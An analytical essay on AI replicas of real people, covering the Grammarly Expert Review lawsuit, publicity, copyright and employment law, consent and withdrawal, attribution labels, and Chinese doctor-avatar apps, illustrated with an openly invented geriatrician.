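In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying customers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) lists Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Steven Pinker and some more obscure academics among them. Some of the experts were dead, and none of the living ones seem to have given permission. The feature attracted little attention until Wired and The Verge wrote about it in March 2026.

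Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who has often reported on privacy, learned from another journalist's column that she was one of the experts. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what customers saw. Grammarly told them it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career. Comments under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside the draft. Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by her, and a button that inserted an example into the text.

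Some of this advice was nothing like what the experts would have given. Angwin's *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026) describes a suggestion for a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' health information to Facebook. Under Angwin's name, the feature proposed opening with the story of Laura, a patient it had made up. Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge, found a suggestion under his name to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline. He had never said anything like it in more than 15 years as an editor.

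Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, could have built Expert Review without fine-tuning a model or collecting a corpus for any of the experts. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told Patel that the names came from ordinary language models. He said the feature did what a chatbot would do if a user asked it to recommend useful reviewers for a draft, find their most interesting works and use those to give feedback. Expert Review was therefore a replica only in a weak sense, since a general model wrote the advice and the product put an expert's name on it.

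Mehrotra also agreed with Patel that nobody can work out an editor's method from the articles they publish. A finished article doesn't show what the editor cut or what they told the writer to redo. To build a good replica, he said, the company would need the editor to explain how they would edit.

Superhuman first responded to the criticism by letting experts opt out by email. On 11 March 2026 it announced it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued later that day. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without their consent, probably at least hundreds of people. Three of her four claims are under California and New York publicity and privacy law. The fourth, in case those fail, is for unjust enrichment. Mehrotra apologised for the feature but called the legal claims "without merit". Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026)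 lists John G. Koeltl of the federal court in Manhattan as the judge. The court had not certified the class when Patel's interview came out later in March, and it does not seem to have issued any ruling since.

### Was it just attribution?

In defence of Expert Review, Mehrotra told The Verge that writers want credit when people use their work, and that its suggestions named and linked to the work that inspired them. He said that notices in the panel made clear that the experts had no relationship with the company. He agreed that a company should never impersonate an expert, but denied that Superhuman had done so.

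Patel replied that the lawsuit is about using people's names commercially without consent, which doesn't require impersonation. The notices may also have been easy to miss. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the journalist Casey Newton reports finding one disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, whereas the experts' names appeared right next to the text.

Attribution is a reasonable defence of some suggestions. Newton received one that cited *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou's book about Theranos, as an example of drawing readers in with vivid detail. A writing teacher could say the same without asking Carreyrou. But a citation refers to something the author wrote, which readers can look up. Angwin never gave the advice to invent a patient that was attributed to her, so readers had nothing to look up. The defence therefore gets weaker as the advice moves further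 from the expert's published work, and people want replicas mainly for cases that work doesn't cover.

Newton points out that any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks, without getting his permission or paying him. He still thinks Expert Review was worse, because Grammarly turned this ability into a paid feature built around real people's identities, but he finds the difference smaller than he would like. One practical difference is that chatbot users supply the name themselves, so they know Newton had nothing to do with the answer. Expert Review chose the names, and its customers couldn't ask for a particular reviewer.

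### Seligman and Perel

The psychologist Martin Seligman and the psychotherapist Esther Perel both accepted replicas that other people had made of them without asking. Downes (2025) quotes an account of how a team built Seligman's chatbot in two months by feeding everything he had written into AI software. The account calls the result "eerily accurate". It also quotes Tim Wu, a law professor, who considers unsanctioned replicas unethical and "something close to body snatching".

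Seligman's replica drew on his life's work, so it had a much better chance of representing him than a comment Grammarly attributed to Angwin. That may make it easier to accept, but it doesn't show the builders were entitled to make it. If Seligman had objected, he would have had to persuade them to take down a finished product. Expert Review's email opt-out put the same burden on experts. It was worse for them because Superhuman hadn't told them they were in the product, so those who hadn't heard of it couldn't opt out.

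### The right of publicity

Angwin's case rests mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes this right from copyright, which concerns whether a company copied someone's creative work. Superhuman could therefore lose this case even if it won a copyright case over Angwin's articles.

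In the United States, the right varies by state. California's statute covers the use of a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" in products or advertising without prior consent. New York's covers a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" and requires written consent. California's courts also recognise an older common-law right. To win under it, Angwin has to show that Superhuman used her identity, took her name or likeness for its own advantage, did so without her consent, and injured her as a result. LegalReader quotes her as saying that at least 25 states have similar statutes.

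People don't have to be famous to bring such a claim. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022), a woman sued ZoomInfo, which sells information about professionals, for misappropriating her persona. The company argued that its use was exempt because it was newsworthy, but the court refused to dismiss the case.

None of this wording mentions judgment or a way of reasoning. Suppose that a company builds a replica of Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, without asking her. It could sell the replica in several ways:

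| Product | Would Hallam have a publicity claim? |
| --- | --- |
| "Ask Dr Ruth Hallam", a chatbot that gives standard advice she would disagree with | Very likely, because the company is selling her name. |
| An unnamed adviser that begins with "First things first" and tells her favourite stories | Perhaps, if other doctors recognise her. |
| An unnamed adviser that writes neutral prose and reaches her verdicts for her reasons | Probably not. |

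The last of these is the most faithful replica and the first is the least, so Hallam's legal protection doesn't depend on how much of her judgment the company has copied. A builder could even avoid a claim by removing her style and keeping her judgment. COLLEAGUE.SKILL already lets a user run the capability track without the part that imitates the person's manner.

A court could conceivably treat a way of reasoning as part of someone's identity. *Is This Real* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, describes the right of publicity as covering a person's name, likeness, voice "or other identifying attributes". But the reasoning would have to identify the person, which would be hard to prove even for a famous philosopher. Experts on Daniel Dennett picked out his real answers only 51% of the time, using both his style and his opinions. Hallam's habit of asking about pill boxes would identify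 her to very few people.

A lawsuit over music may help show how far "identifying attributes" extend. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that several musicians have accused the AI music company Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes. But listeners recognise a singer within seconds, so a win for the musicians wouldn't necessarily help a doctor challenging a replica.

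Companies also have defences based on free speech. California allows a work to use someone's identity if the work transforms that identity enough. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes a 2023 case in which a reality television contestant sued the maker of a face-swapping app, and the company failed to get the case dismissed early. The maker of a text replica might argue that every answer is new and therefore transformed, but that argument conflicts with the usual sales pitch that the answers are what the expert would have said.

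### Digital replica laws

Legislators wrote the newer laws on digital replicas mainly with deepfakes in mind, and these laws cover a person's judgment even less. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in 2025, covers only voice and visual likeness, so it could apply to a talking avatar of Hallam but not to the same replica in a text chat.

The states have been more active. According to Wiley's overview, they are increasingly adopting laws against AI content that replicates someone's "identity, likeness, voice, or other personal attributes". The laws are a response to realistic images, video and audio, although "other personal attributes" could sound broad enough to include a way of thinking.

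Angwin wants Congress to create a federal right of publicity. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she called Expert Review "a deepfake of my mind". A federal right over the use of names and identities in commercial products would cover Expert Review, because that product sold names. But the right would not cover a system that copied Angwin's editorial judgment and called itself "Investigative Editor" unless Congress also protected people's ways of reasoning.

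A good reason not to extend the right to unnamed replicas is that it might also restrict ordinary training. A junior doctor who spends two years on Hallam's ward learns to decide somewhat as she does, and people regard this as training. If a law gave Hallam ownership of her way of deciding, the junior doctor might need her permission to treat patients. Any right that covered unnamed replicas would have to distinguish them from students, perhaps by applying only to systems built from one person's records and offered to others.

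### Replicas of employees

Most employees' names wouldn't help sell a product, but their employers may have years of their emails, chats and documents. COLLEAGUE.SKILL spread quickly in China in 2026. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, told a newspaper that he wanted to save people from repetitive work, but Jiang reports that it became popular as a meme among young workers worried about losing their jobs to AI.

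Some companies reportedly train "digital workers" on former employees' chat histories, documents and patterns of decision-making, then have them carry on the employees' tasks. *When workers become ‘skills’* (Qian and Yu, 2026), which cites a report on the practice by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, points out that the former employees often can neither refuse nor share in the benefits.

They also cite a Reuters report that Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI systems and build agents. This doesn't necessarily amount to making replicas, because recordings of thousands of people can teach an agent how to use a spreadsheet without teaching it how any one of them decides what to put there. But if the company can tell which recordings belong to which employee, it could later use one employee's recordings as part of a corpus for a replica. Permission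 to train a general agent therefore shouldn't count as permission to make a replica.

### Chen's "rights mirage"

In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, the legal scholar Yang Chen argues that employees seem to have many legal protections against being replicated but have little real control, which he calls a "rights mirage". Suppose Hallam's hospital builds a replica from her emails and internal reports against her wishes.

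Chen argues that privacy law restricts only narrow forms of intrusive collection, and the hospital already has the emails. Data protection law varies from place to place. Qian and Yu write that Europe's and China's data laws mainly govern the collection and processing of personal data, and that tacit knowledge is harder to define and falls outside them. An email signed by Hallam is clearly about her, but a rule such as "ask who supervises the tablets" may not be once the hospital has put it in a file without her name.

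Chen thinks copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. Copyright protects the wording of Hallam's reports but not the method she describes in them. Trade secret law generally lets employees take their general skill, knowledge and experience to a new job. That rule would protect Hallam if the hospital tried to stop her practising elsewhere, but it doesn't oblige the hospital to give up its copy of what she knows.

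The right of publicity rarely covers what Chen calls "ordinary working identity". If only a few colleagues use the replica and the hospital never advertises it, Hallam may struggle to show that anyone has exploited her name commercially. That leaves her contract, which may include a clause, signed years before anyone thought of replicas, that lets the hospital use her work data for any business purpose. Chen objects that contract law treats such a signature as consent even when the employee had no power to refuse.

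Chen proposes regulating employee replicas rather than banning them, with notice, real consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance. He also warns that unregulated copying could hurt employers more than they expect, because employees may resist, share less knowledge and invest less in their own skills. If so, the replicas would be less faithful too. Hallam might stop explaining her doubts to colleagues by email once she knew that her messages would train her replacement, and her published articles leave out those doubts.

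### Learning from people and acting in their name

People who think builders shouldn't need permission often argue that anyone may learn from published work. Hallam wrote her articles to change how other doctors prescribe, so on this view she can't complain if a program uses her advice. The argument is strong for ideas but weaker for text, because training a model usually involves copying whole articles, and American courts haven't settled when that is lawful. In 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training on books was fair use, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. Neither case involved a replica of a particular author.

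The argument also doesn't justify using the person's name. Angwin's complaint gives the example of a user who follows advice that seems to come from her, gets a bad grade and blames her. Her reputation would suffer for a judgment she had no part in. (Whether a label can prevent this is part of a separate question, whose words a replica's words are.) People should therefore have a say over any product that makes new judgments under their name, even one built entirely from published work.

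This right can't be absolute, since critics and reporters have to name people. Judges are the hardest case because they exercise public power, and lawyers and citizens have a legitimate interest in how they are likely to use it. France's ban on using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions also protects judges from research showing that they treat similar families differently. A better rule might allow anyone to publish predictions about a named judge but not to offer advice as that judge.

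Employers can argue that they paid for the work. Hospitals have always kept departing doctors' notes and protocols, and nobody thinks Hallam's successor needs her permission to read them. A search tool for her old reports is much like a filing cabinet. Using a replica to make decisions about next year's patients is different, because Hallam's salary paid for her to make decisions while she worked there. The hospital might reply that her protocols also guide next year's decisions. But another doctor has to apply a protocol and can see when it doesn't fit, whereas a replica supplies the decision itself. This difference is one of degree, and it seems a better reason to bargain over terms than to give either side a veto over everything.

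A corpus usually contains other people's words too. Other people had written most of the messages in the archive used for the replica that Wellyanto and colleagues tested. Hallam's emails would contain her colleagues' opinions and her patients' medical histories, and she can't give permission on their behalf. A builder could leave out other people's messages, but Hallam's replies would often make little sense without them. The builder would at least need to remove patients' details and stop the replica from repeating what colleagues had told her in confidence.

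### What consent has to cover

Companies have begun to pay for permission. A week after Angwin sued, GPTZero, which makes a tool for detecting AI-written text, approached Wes Fenlon, another of Grammarly's unwitting experts. He describes the offer in PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026). GPTZero would pay him $2,000 once to define a few of his editing principles and check that sample outputs sounded like him. Fenlon thought the offer was an insult. He also noted that the product would run on GPT-4.1, so his consent wouldn't settle the complaints of other writers whose work had gone into that model. Superhuman now offers a 70/30 revenue split to experts who build their own agents.

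Rebind, a company that makes interactive editions of books, used a more demanding arrangement. The philosopher John Kaag spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers to questions about Thoreau's *Walden*. According to Times Higher Education, Rebind's system works his commentary word for word into its conversations with readers. The system can't say much about subjects Kaag didn't discuss, but he knows what he has agreed to.

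The target needs to know more if the replica makes new judgments. The agreement should state who may use the replica, for what kinds of decision, whether it carries the target's name, and whether the builder may sell or copy it. Hallam might let junior doctors on her ward consult her replica but refuse to let an insurance company use it to review claims. Dennett kept this kind of control over his replica.

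Consent also has to cover testing. Asking an expert whether sample outputs "sound like" them is a poor test because it mostly checks style. Testing whether the replica predicts the expert's answers is better, but it produces sensitive information about the expert. The results would show how often Hallam contradicts herself, and pairs of cases that differ by one fact could reveal that she treats men and women differently. Her employer would probably like to see those results. She should know in advance who will see them and whether the builder may add her test answers to the corpus.

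Nobody can give fully informed consent before the replica exists, because nobody yet knows how faithful it will be. Builders could ask for permission in two stages, first to build and test the replica and then, once the target has seen the results, to release it. The second stage matters more for employees if they can refuse without risking their jobs, which is one reason Chen's suggestion of collective bargaining makes sense.

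A new base model or corrections from other people may make the replica decide differently from the version the target agreed to. Permission should therefore cover only a particular version and corpus, with a new test after any change that could affect the replica's judgments. Permission should also expire after a fixed period, because the target's views will change even if the replica doesn't. An employee's permission could end when she leaves, unless she agrees to extend it.

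### Can a target withdraw consent?

A target can withdraw consent to future use, but how much a builder can undo depends on how it made the replica. Written instructions and retrieval are the easiest to undo, because the builder can delete the skill folder or the stored passages and leave the base model as it was before. The builder must also delete backups, search indexes, and any records of the replica's past conversations that quote the target.

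A replica made with LoRA is nearly as simple to remove if the builder trained a separate file for each person, because the builder can delete that file. Some builders merge the file into the model's weights to make the model run faster. If they kept a copy, they can subtract its changes and recover the original weights, apart from tiny rounding errors. But if anyone trained the merged model further, Hallam's corpus may have influenced every later change, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that influence.

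Training one model on many people causes a similar problem. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the emails of 200 doctors, it can't remove Hallam's data by deleting one part of the weights. The reliable solution is to retrain from the base model without her emails. Machine unlearning takes less computation and is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. A hospital that promises doctors a right to withdraw should therefore keep a separate file for each of them, even if pooled training would work slightly better.

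Legal rights to withdraw also have limits. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, but this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If the builder relied on a different legal ground from the start, such as its legitimate interests, there is no consent to withdraw, and the person being replicated has to object instead. Even after the builder deletes the emails used for training, lawyers may disagree about whether the model's weights still count as personal data.

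None of these steps can recall copies that other people have already downloaded or change what the base model learned from the target's published work. Newton suspects that most of his writing is inside the large models, so even if Grammarly removed every trace of him, a chatbot would still offer to edit like him. If Hallam withdraws her consent, the hospital can delete her replica and stop using her name, but any doctor on the ward can still ask an ordinary chatbot what Ruth Hallam would do.

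## Whose words are a replica's words?

A replica's answer counts as the professional's own statement only if the professional has read and endorsed it. Otherwise, a builder can present it as a prediction of what the professional would say, as text generated from the professional's writings, or as an imitation of the professional's manner. Each description needs different evidence, and a hurried reader may take any of them to mean that the professional said it.

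Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, the team behind the Dennett replica, asked in *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications* (2022) to what extent, "if at all", anyone may present a model's output as an author's view. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (2022), they answered that builders should normally make clear that even the best model will sometimes produce something very different from what the author would have said, and that users should check every output against the author's work.

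Strasser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Two of its four answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None captured what the team took to be his position, that AI consciousness is possible in principle but "phenomenal consciousness" is a misleading concept. Anyone who had run the model once and labelled the answer "Dennett's view" could have credited him with either of two opposite opinions. Dennett's books also discuss other philosophers at length, so the team expected that the model might attribute those philosophers' positions to him.

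### Four labels

For Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, the choices look like this:

| Label | What a reader may conclude | Evidence the builder needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hallam says" | She stands behind this answer. | A record that she read and approved this exact text |
| "Hallam would say" | She would reach this verdict for these reasons. | A prediction test of this version on similar cases |
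| "Generated from Hallam's writings" | Her texts shaped this answer. | A list of the texts, and a sign that they affected the answer |
| "In the manner of Hallam" | It sounds like her. | Ratings by people who know her writing |

Words can be attributed to Hallam even if she didn't write them. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and the opinions become theirs. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes an author as someone who can defend a work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. A replica can generate a defence of its answer, but it can't retract an opinion on Hallam's behalf. Her approval also has to cover the particular answer, because letting a hospital run the replica doesn't commit her to everything it produces.

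When a professional approves her replica's words, they become hers, but her approval is weak evidence that she would have reached the same view alone. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted saw the writers as more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

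A claim that "Hallam would say" something is a prediction, so it should come with a success rate. Even an accurate overall rate, such as the 70% in the worked example, would mislead someone with a contested case, because that replica did much worse on cases where Hallam and her peer disagreed.

The label "Generated from Hallam's writings" is easy to verify for the product as a whole but much harder to verify for a single answer. According to *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), language models keep no record linking a passage they generate to the documents behind it, and even with retrieval the link between a claim and the retrieved text is imperfect. In *DataDignity* (2026), researchers trained models further on known documents and then tried to trace their answers back to the right ones. Plain questions made this look substantially easier than it was when the researchers used role-play,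 indirect questions and other disguises. Silvello's *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats turning estimates of which documents influenced an answer into proper references as an open problem. By comparing the replica's answer with the base model's, a builder could at least notice when the label may be crediting Hallam with general medical advice.

The label "in the manner of Hallam" is the easiest to justify. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The models and trained writers then imitated those authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers with graduate training in creative writing judged the model's excerpt closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. The median cost was $81 per author. But the instructions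 specified the content in detail, so a model could do well without deciding anything the way the author would have.

### AUTOGEN

Scholars who build replicas of themselves can read every sentence before they publish it. In *AUTOGEN* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the past papers of three members of their team, making one model for each person and a fourth from all three people's work. Given a title and an abstract, the models drafted introductions to real or hypothetical papers. In an informal evaluation, the drafts varied more in quality than those from GPT-3 without fine-tuning, but many were better in style, overall quality and new ideas. The models did better on subjects close to those in their training papers.

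*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024), the group's reply to critics, ends with a sentence written by one of the models. The sentence contains the words "we believe", and the human authors state just before it that they endorse its conclusion. One critic, the philosopher Gary Ostertag, had argued that generated text doesn't have meaning in the way human writing does, because nobody intended to communicate anything by it. The group answered that an editor who checks a text and affirms it supplies the intention, even without changing a word. That seems right for the paper's last sentence, since the group can be asked to defend it. It wouldn't apply to an answer that Hallam's replica gives while she is asleep, because she hasn't checked or affirmed it.

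Sven Nyholm objected to the idea that the output is the scholar's own improved work. He compared a fully competent AUTOGEN to an "academic clone" that is more like a co-author. He noted that when other people write papers in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke, nobody thinks they have enhanced Kripke's work. John McMillan was more willing to count the output as the author's. He suggested that if the writer Jorge Luis Borges had trained a model and been happy for it to continue after his death, perhaps the new works would be Borges's.

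The Borges case is troubling because he could no longer correct or disown anything the model wrote. The credit line "Generated from Borges's writings" would acknowledge him without implying that he chose the words. The AUTOGEN group thinks credit should depend on how much the person contributes to the finished text, with an exception for scholars whose impairments prevent them from writing. They also think it would be worse for them to claim a paper written by a model of Nyholm than for Nyholm to claim it himself.

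### Credit and blame

People who publish AI-assisted text may get less credit when it is good without getting less blame when it is bad. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) derived this from ordinary ideas about responsibility. Carelessness is enough to earn blame, whereas credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. AI reduces the effort, so credit becomes harder to earn, but people are still as easily to blame for carelessness.

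A later experiment tested whether the public agrees. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turned out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. For the useful post, AI changed the average credit as follows:

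| Country | Standard model | Model of Robin's writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personal model than for using the standard one. None of the three losses of credit with the personal model was statistically significant by itself, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance (combined p ≈ 0.003). Personalisation therefore probably restores most of the credit but not all of it.

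Using AI did not significantly reduce blame in any country that had a no-AI condition. British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the standard model and 13 points more for using the personal one. Participants in China blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personal model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience and attitudes. Magni and Tang's *The Bot Made Me Do It*, a study of 341 business students, likewise reports that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes at work.

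In the experiment, Robin was both the target and the user. If a junior doctor publishes advice from Hallam's replica, the target and the user are different people, and the experiment doesn't show how the public would divide the credit between them. One participant credited Robin because the model was based on "Robin's own work". By the same reasoning, Hallam should get much of the credit for the junior doctor's article.

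### Expression and method

Copyright does little to help Hallam claim that credit. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not the ideas, facts or methods themselves. In the nineteenth-century case *Baker v. Selden*, the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book on bookkeeping gave no exclusive right to the system it explained. The Court gave the example of a physician who publishes a book about a valuable medicine and gains no exclusive right to make the medicine. Otherwise the first doctor to describe a treatment could stop others from using it until the copyright expired. Someone who wants a monopoly on a method has to seek a patent, which has stricter conditions and a shorter term.

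Anyone can therefore use Hallam's rule about supervising tablets and, in general, her manner of writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning on an author's books as "style extraction" and notes that copyright law doesn't protect style as such. But copying the particular choices in one of her articles, such as a sequence of invented patients and the way she tells their stories, could infringe copyright even if the wording changed.

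In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (June 2026) tried to measure this broader kind of copying under European law. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with LoRA on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch and English. They then used GPT-5-nano to rate how similar the model's output was to the original passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one set of English passages, similarity of style rose from 0.18 to 1.00 after fine-tuning, and similarity of content, such as plot and characters, rose from 0.21 to 0.99.

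Scharrenberg and Sun's results don't establish their conclusion that fine-tuning led the models to take over abstract narrative patterns as well as exact words. They prompted the fine-tuned models with the same questions used in training, and the average for exact matches and word overlap also rose to 1.00. The models were largely reciting the passages, and a recited passage has the same style and plot as the original. Before fine-tuning, the model had also received vaguer prompts, which makes the rise look larger.

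After the models were trained to forget some of the passages, exact matches disappeared, but similarity of style stayed at roughly 0.25 to 0.35, somewhat above the original model's scores. The difference might come from the authors' style or from the more specific prompts. The study is better evidence that a small model can memorise its corpus than that it can absorb an author's style. Memorising isn't inevitable, since a plagiarism checker found no copied passages in the Dennett replica's answers.

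### When a publisher owns the corpus

Many academic authors sign over the copyright in their articles to a publisher. If Hallam did, she might agree to a replica and the publisher could still object that the builder had copied its articles. A more worrying possibility for her is that the publisher could license the articles to a company without asking her, if her contract allows it. Copyright would then give her no way to object to the company's use of her judgment. If the company also used her name, she would have to rely on the right of publicity.

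Blocking long quotations in a replica's answers may not free its builder from needing the publisher's permission. Scharrenberg and Sun describe a preliminary judgment in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a Munich court held that a model's memorisation of song lyrics in its weights was reproduction. The court held the operator responsible, not the user. On that reasoning, a replica that had memorised Hallam's articles might infringe copyright before anyone asked it a question.

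In the United States, courts deciding whether copying is fair use also consider its effect on the market for the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results bear on this, because readers preferred the models' imitations to those by trained writers. A publisher might complain that doctors were consulting Hallam's replica instead of buying her handbook. Its complaint would be weaker if the replica were built from answers Hallam had given to new cases for that purpose.

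### False and missing attribution

Putting Hallam's name on an answer she never saw lends it authority she didn't give, but leaving her name off may take her work without credit. Users can fail to credit her without knowing it. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, call this the "provenance problem": someone else's idea enters a researcher's draft unnoticed through a language model, and the researcher may even come to believe it was their own. Asking the model for its sources doesn't solve the problem, because the sources it gives may be made up.

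For a single piece of advice, false attribution is usually worse than missing attribution. A doctor who would have questioned an anonymous suggestion may follow it because Hallam's name is on it, and the patient bears the risk. Missing attribution mostly harms Hallam, and someone can add the credit later. Across a whole product, though, missing attribution can be the worse problem. A company that sells thousands of answers built on her life's work and never mentions her has taken something substantial from her, even if every answer is good.

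Scholars have long been able to avoid both wrongs by citing a colleague for a premise and taking responsibility for the conclusion themselves. A replica's builder could do the same, with a note such as "Uses Hallam's 2019 article on falls. She has not reviewed this advice." IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* describes a related proposal by Robert Braun, who wants researchers to specify in their papers where AI shaped their work, rather than only state that "AI was used". If the builder had checked, the note for Hallam's replica could add that the point about falls came from her article and the advice on tablets came from the base model.

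Such notes work only if people read them, and customers could easily miss Grammarly's disclaimers. On a busy ward, a doctor may notice Hallam's name and skip the sentence saying that she hasn't seen the advice. In that setting, the builder should probably leave her name out of the answer and credit her in a linked list of sources, unless she has approved the text or the replica has predicted well what she would say in similar cases.

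## Who is responsible when the replica departs from the target?

The company that builds and runs a replica should usually bear most of the responsibility for any harm the replica causes, because the company controls the system and profits from it. The professional shares that responsibility if they vouched for the advice, or knew about a fault and let it continue. Courts have barely begun to deal with such cases, although millions of people in China already consult replicas of named doctors.

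### Ant Group's doctors

The largest known deployment is on AQ (Afu in Chinese), a health app from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The app opened in June 2025 with avatars of almost 200 well-known doctors and had more than 1,000 by March 2026. By November, more than 2,000 doctors in about 28 specialties had avatars, according to *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* ("Now that doctors have AI doubles, will seeing a doctor be different?"), a report from the newspaper *Economic Daily* (姚, 2026). *China's AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems* (Athni, 2026) reports that two competitors, Ping An Good Doctor and JD Health, also offer digital versions of doctors.

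One of the first avatars imitates Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou. Ant says it trained the avatar on 100 hours of his conversations with patients, along with his clinical experience, medical literature and guidelines (Chen, 2025, *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*). Consultations should show how a doctor handles routine cases better than articles do, because they include the questions he asks before he decides.

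Duan Tao, an obstetrician in Shanghai, chose the material for his own avatar. He used textbooks, case studies and, to capture his tone, posts from his social media accounts, which have more than 10 million followers (AFP, in Malay Mail, 2026). The textbooks would teach the avatar standard obstetrics more than Duan's own judgment.

Mao says he used to see at most 10,000 patients a year, and that his avatar served 3.68 million in one year, or about 10,000 a day. If one in 10,000 of the avatar's consultations contained dangerous advice, there would be 368 such cases a year.

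The avatars can't prescribe, and Ant describes what they offer as health information, not diagnosis or treatment. Most of the questions seem to be simple. In *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App* (Qian, 2025), Duan says that about 70% of patients' questions are about basic matters of pregnancy and often repeat one another. One user asked his avatar to settle a disagreement with her husband about cooking wine in food.

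Duan hesitated at first. "I value my personal reputation," he told AFP. The avatar also relies on that reputation. Wang's main criticism in *The ethics of Ant Afu* (2026), a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, is that the avatars show the doctor's photograph and take simulated phone calls in an imitation of the doctor's voice. Wang doubts that a legal disclaimer can outweigh the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially in smaller and poorer cities, where about 55% of the app's users live. A real doctor would also tell patients which symptoms to come back for, and would be accountable for the advice.

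Doctors who support the avatars reply that many patients would otherwise get no specialist advice. Fan Haining, a surgeon in Qinghai, told *Economic Daily* that some herders ride a motorcycle for more than ten hours in winter to reach his clinic. That is a strong argument for giving them a good health chatbot, but a weaker one for giving it Fan's name and face, unless these improve its advice or help patients follow good advice.

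### Tests of the avatars

Ant does not seem to have published a test of any avatar against its own doctor's judgment. The nearest thing is a promotional report, IT之家's *医生把关”功能来了！百名患者实测：AI与医生判断一致率超90%* (2026), on 100 patients at a Shanghai hospital. While waiting for a dermatologist, the patients photographed their skin problems and asked AQ about them, and after their appointments they compared its answers with the doctors' diagnoses. The two broadly agreed in more than 90% of cases. But the patients used AQ's general assistant, not an avatar, and they judged the agreement themselves. A high rate of agreement on common rashes is also weak evidence about any individual doctor's judgment.

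Another developer, Zijing, does try to measure how well its avatars match particular doctors. Nearly 200 doctors have built avatars with its system, which nine hospitals are testing. Qiao Yuchen, its chief product officer, told *Economic Daily* that the team tracks how often doctors adopt the avatars' suggestions and how often they edit them. After training on several hundred cases, the avatars did fairly well in internal tests, though Qiao said they still need large-scale testing on real clinical data. Tracking adoptions and edits also has a weakness, because the doctors see the avatar's suggestion before they decide for themselves, and it may sway them.

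### One question, four outcomes

Suppose that Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, agrees to a replica. A developer builds it, a health app offers it under her name, and her hospital recommends it to patients it discharges. A woman writes to the replica that her father, who is 81 and takes a blood thinner, has fallen and hit his head. She says he seems fine and asks whether he needs to go to hospital. He does, because he is bleeding slowly inside his skull.

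| | Replica sends him to hospital | Replica keeps him at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallam would send him to hospital | Faithful and sound | Unfaithful and harmful |
| Hallam would keep him at home | Unfaithful but better than Hallam | Faithful and harmful |

Each party's responsibility depends on whether they could change or stop the replica, what they gained from it, whether they vouched for it, and whether they could have expected the mistake.

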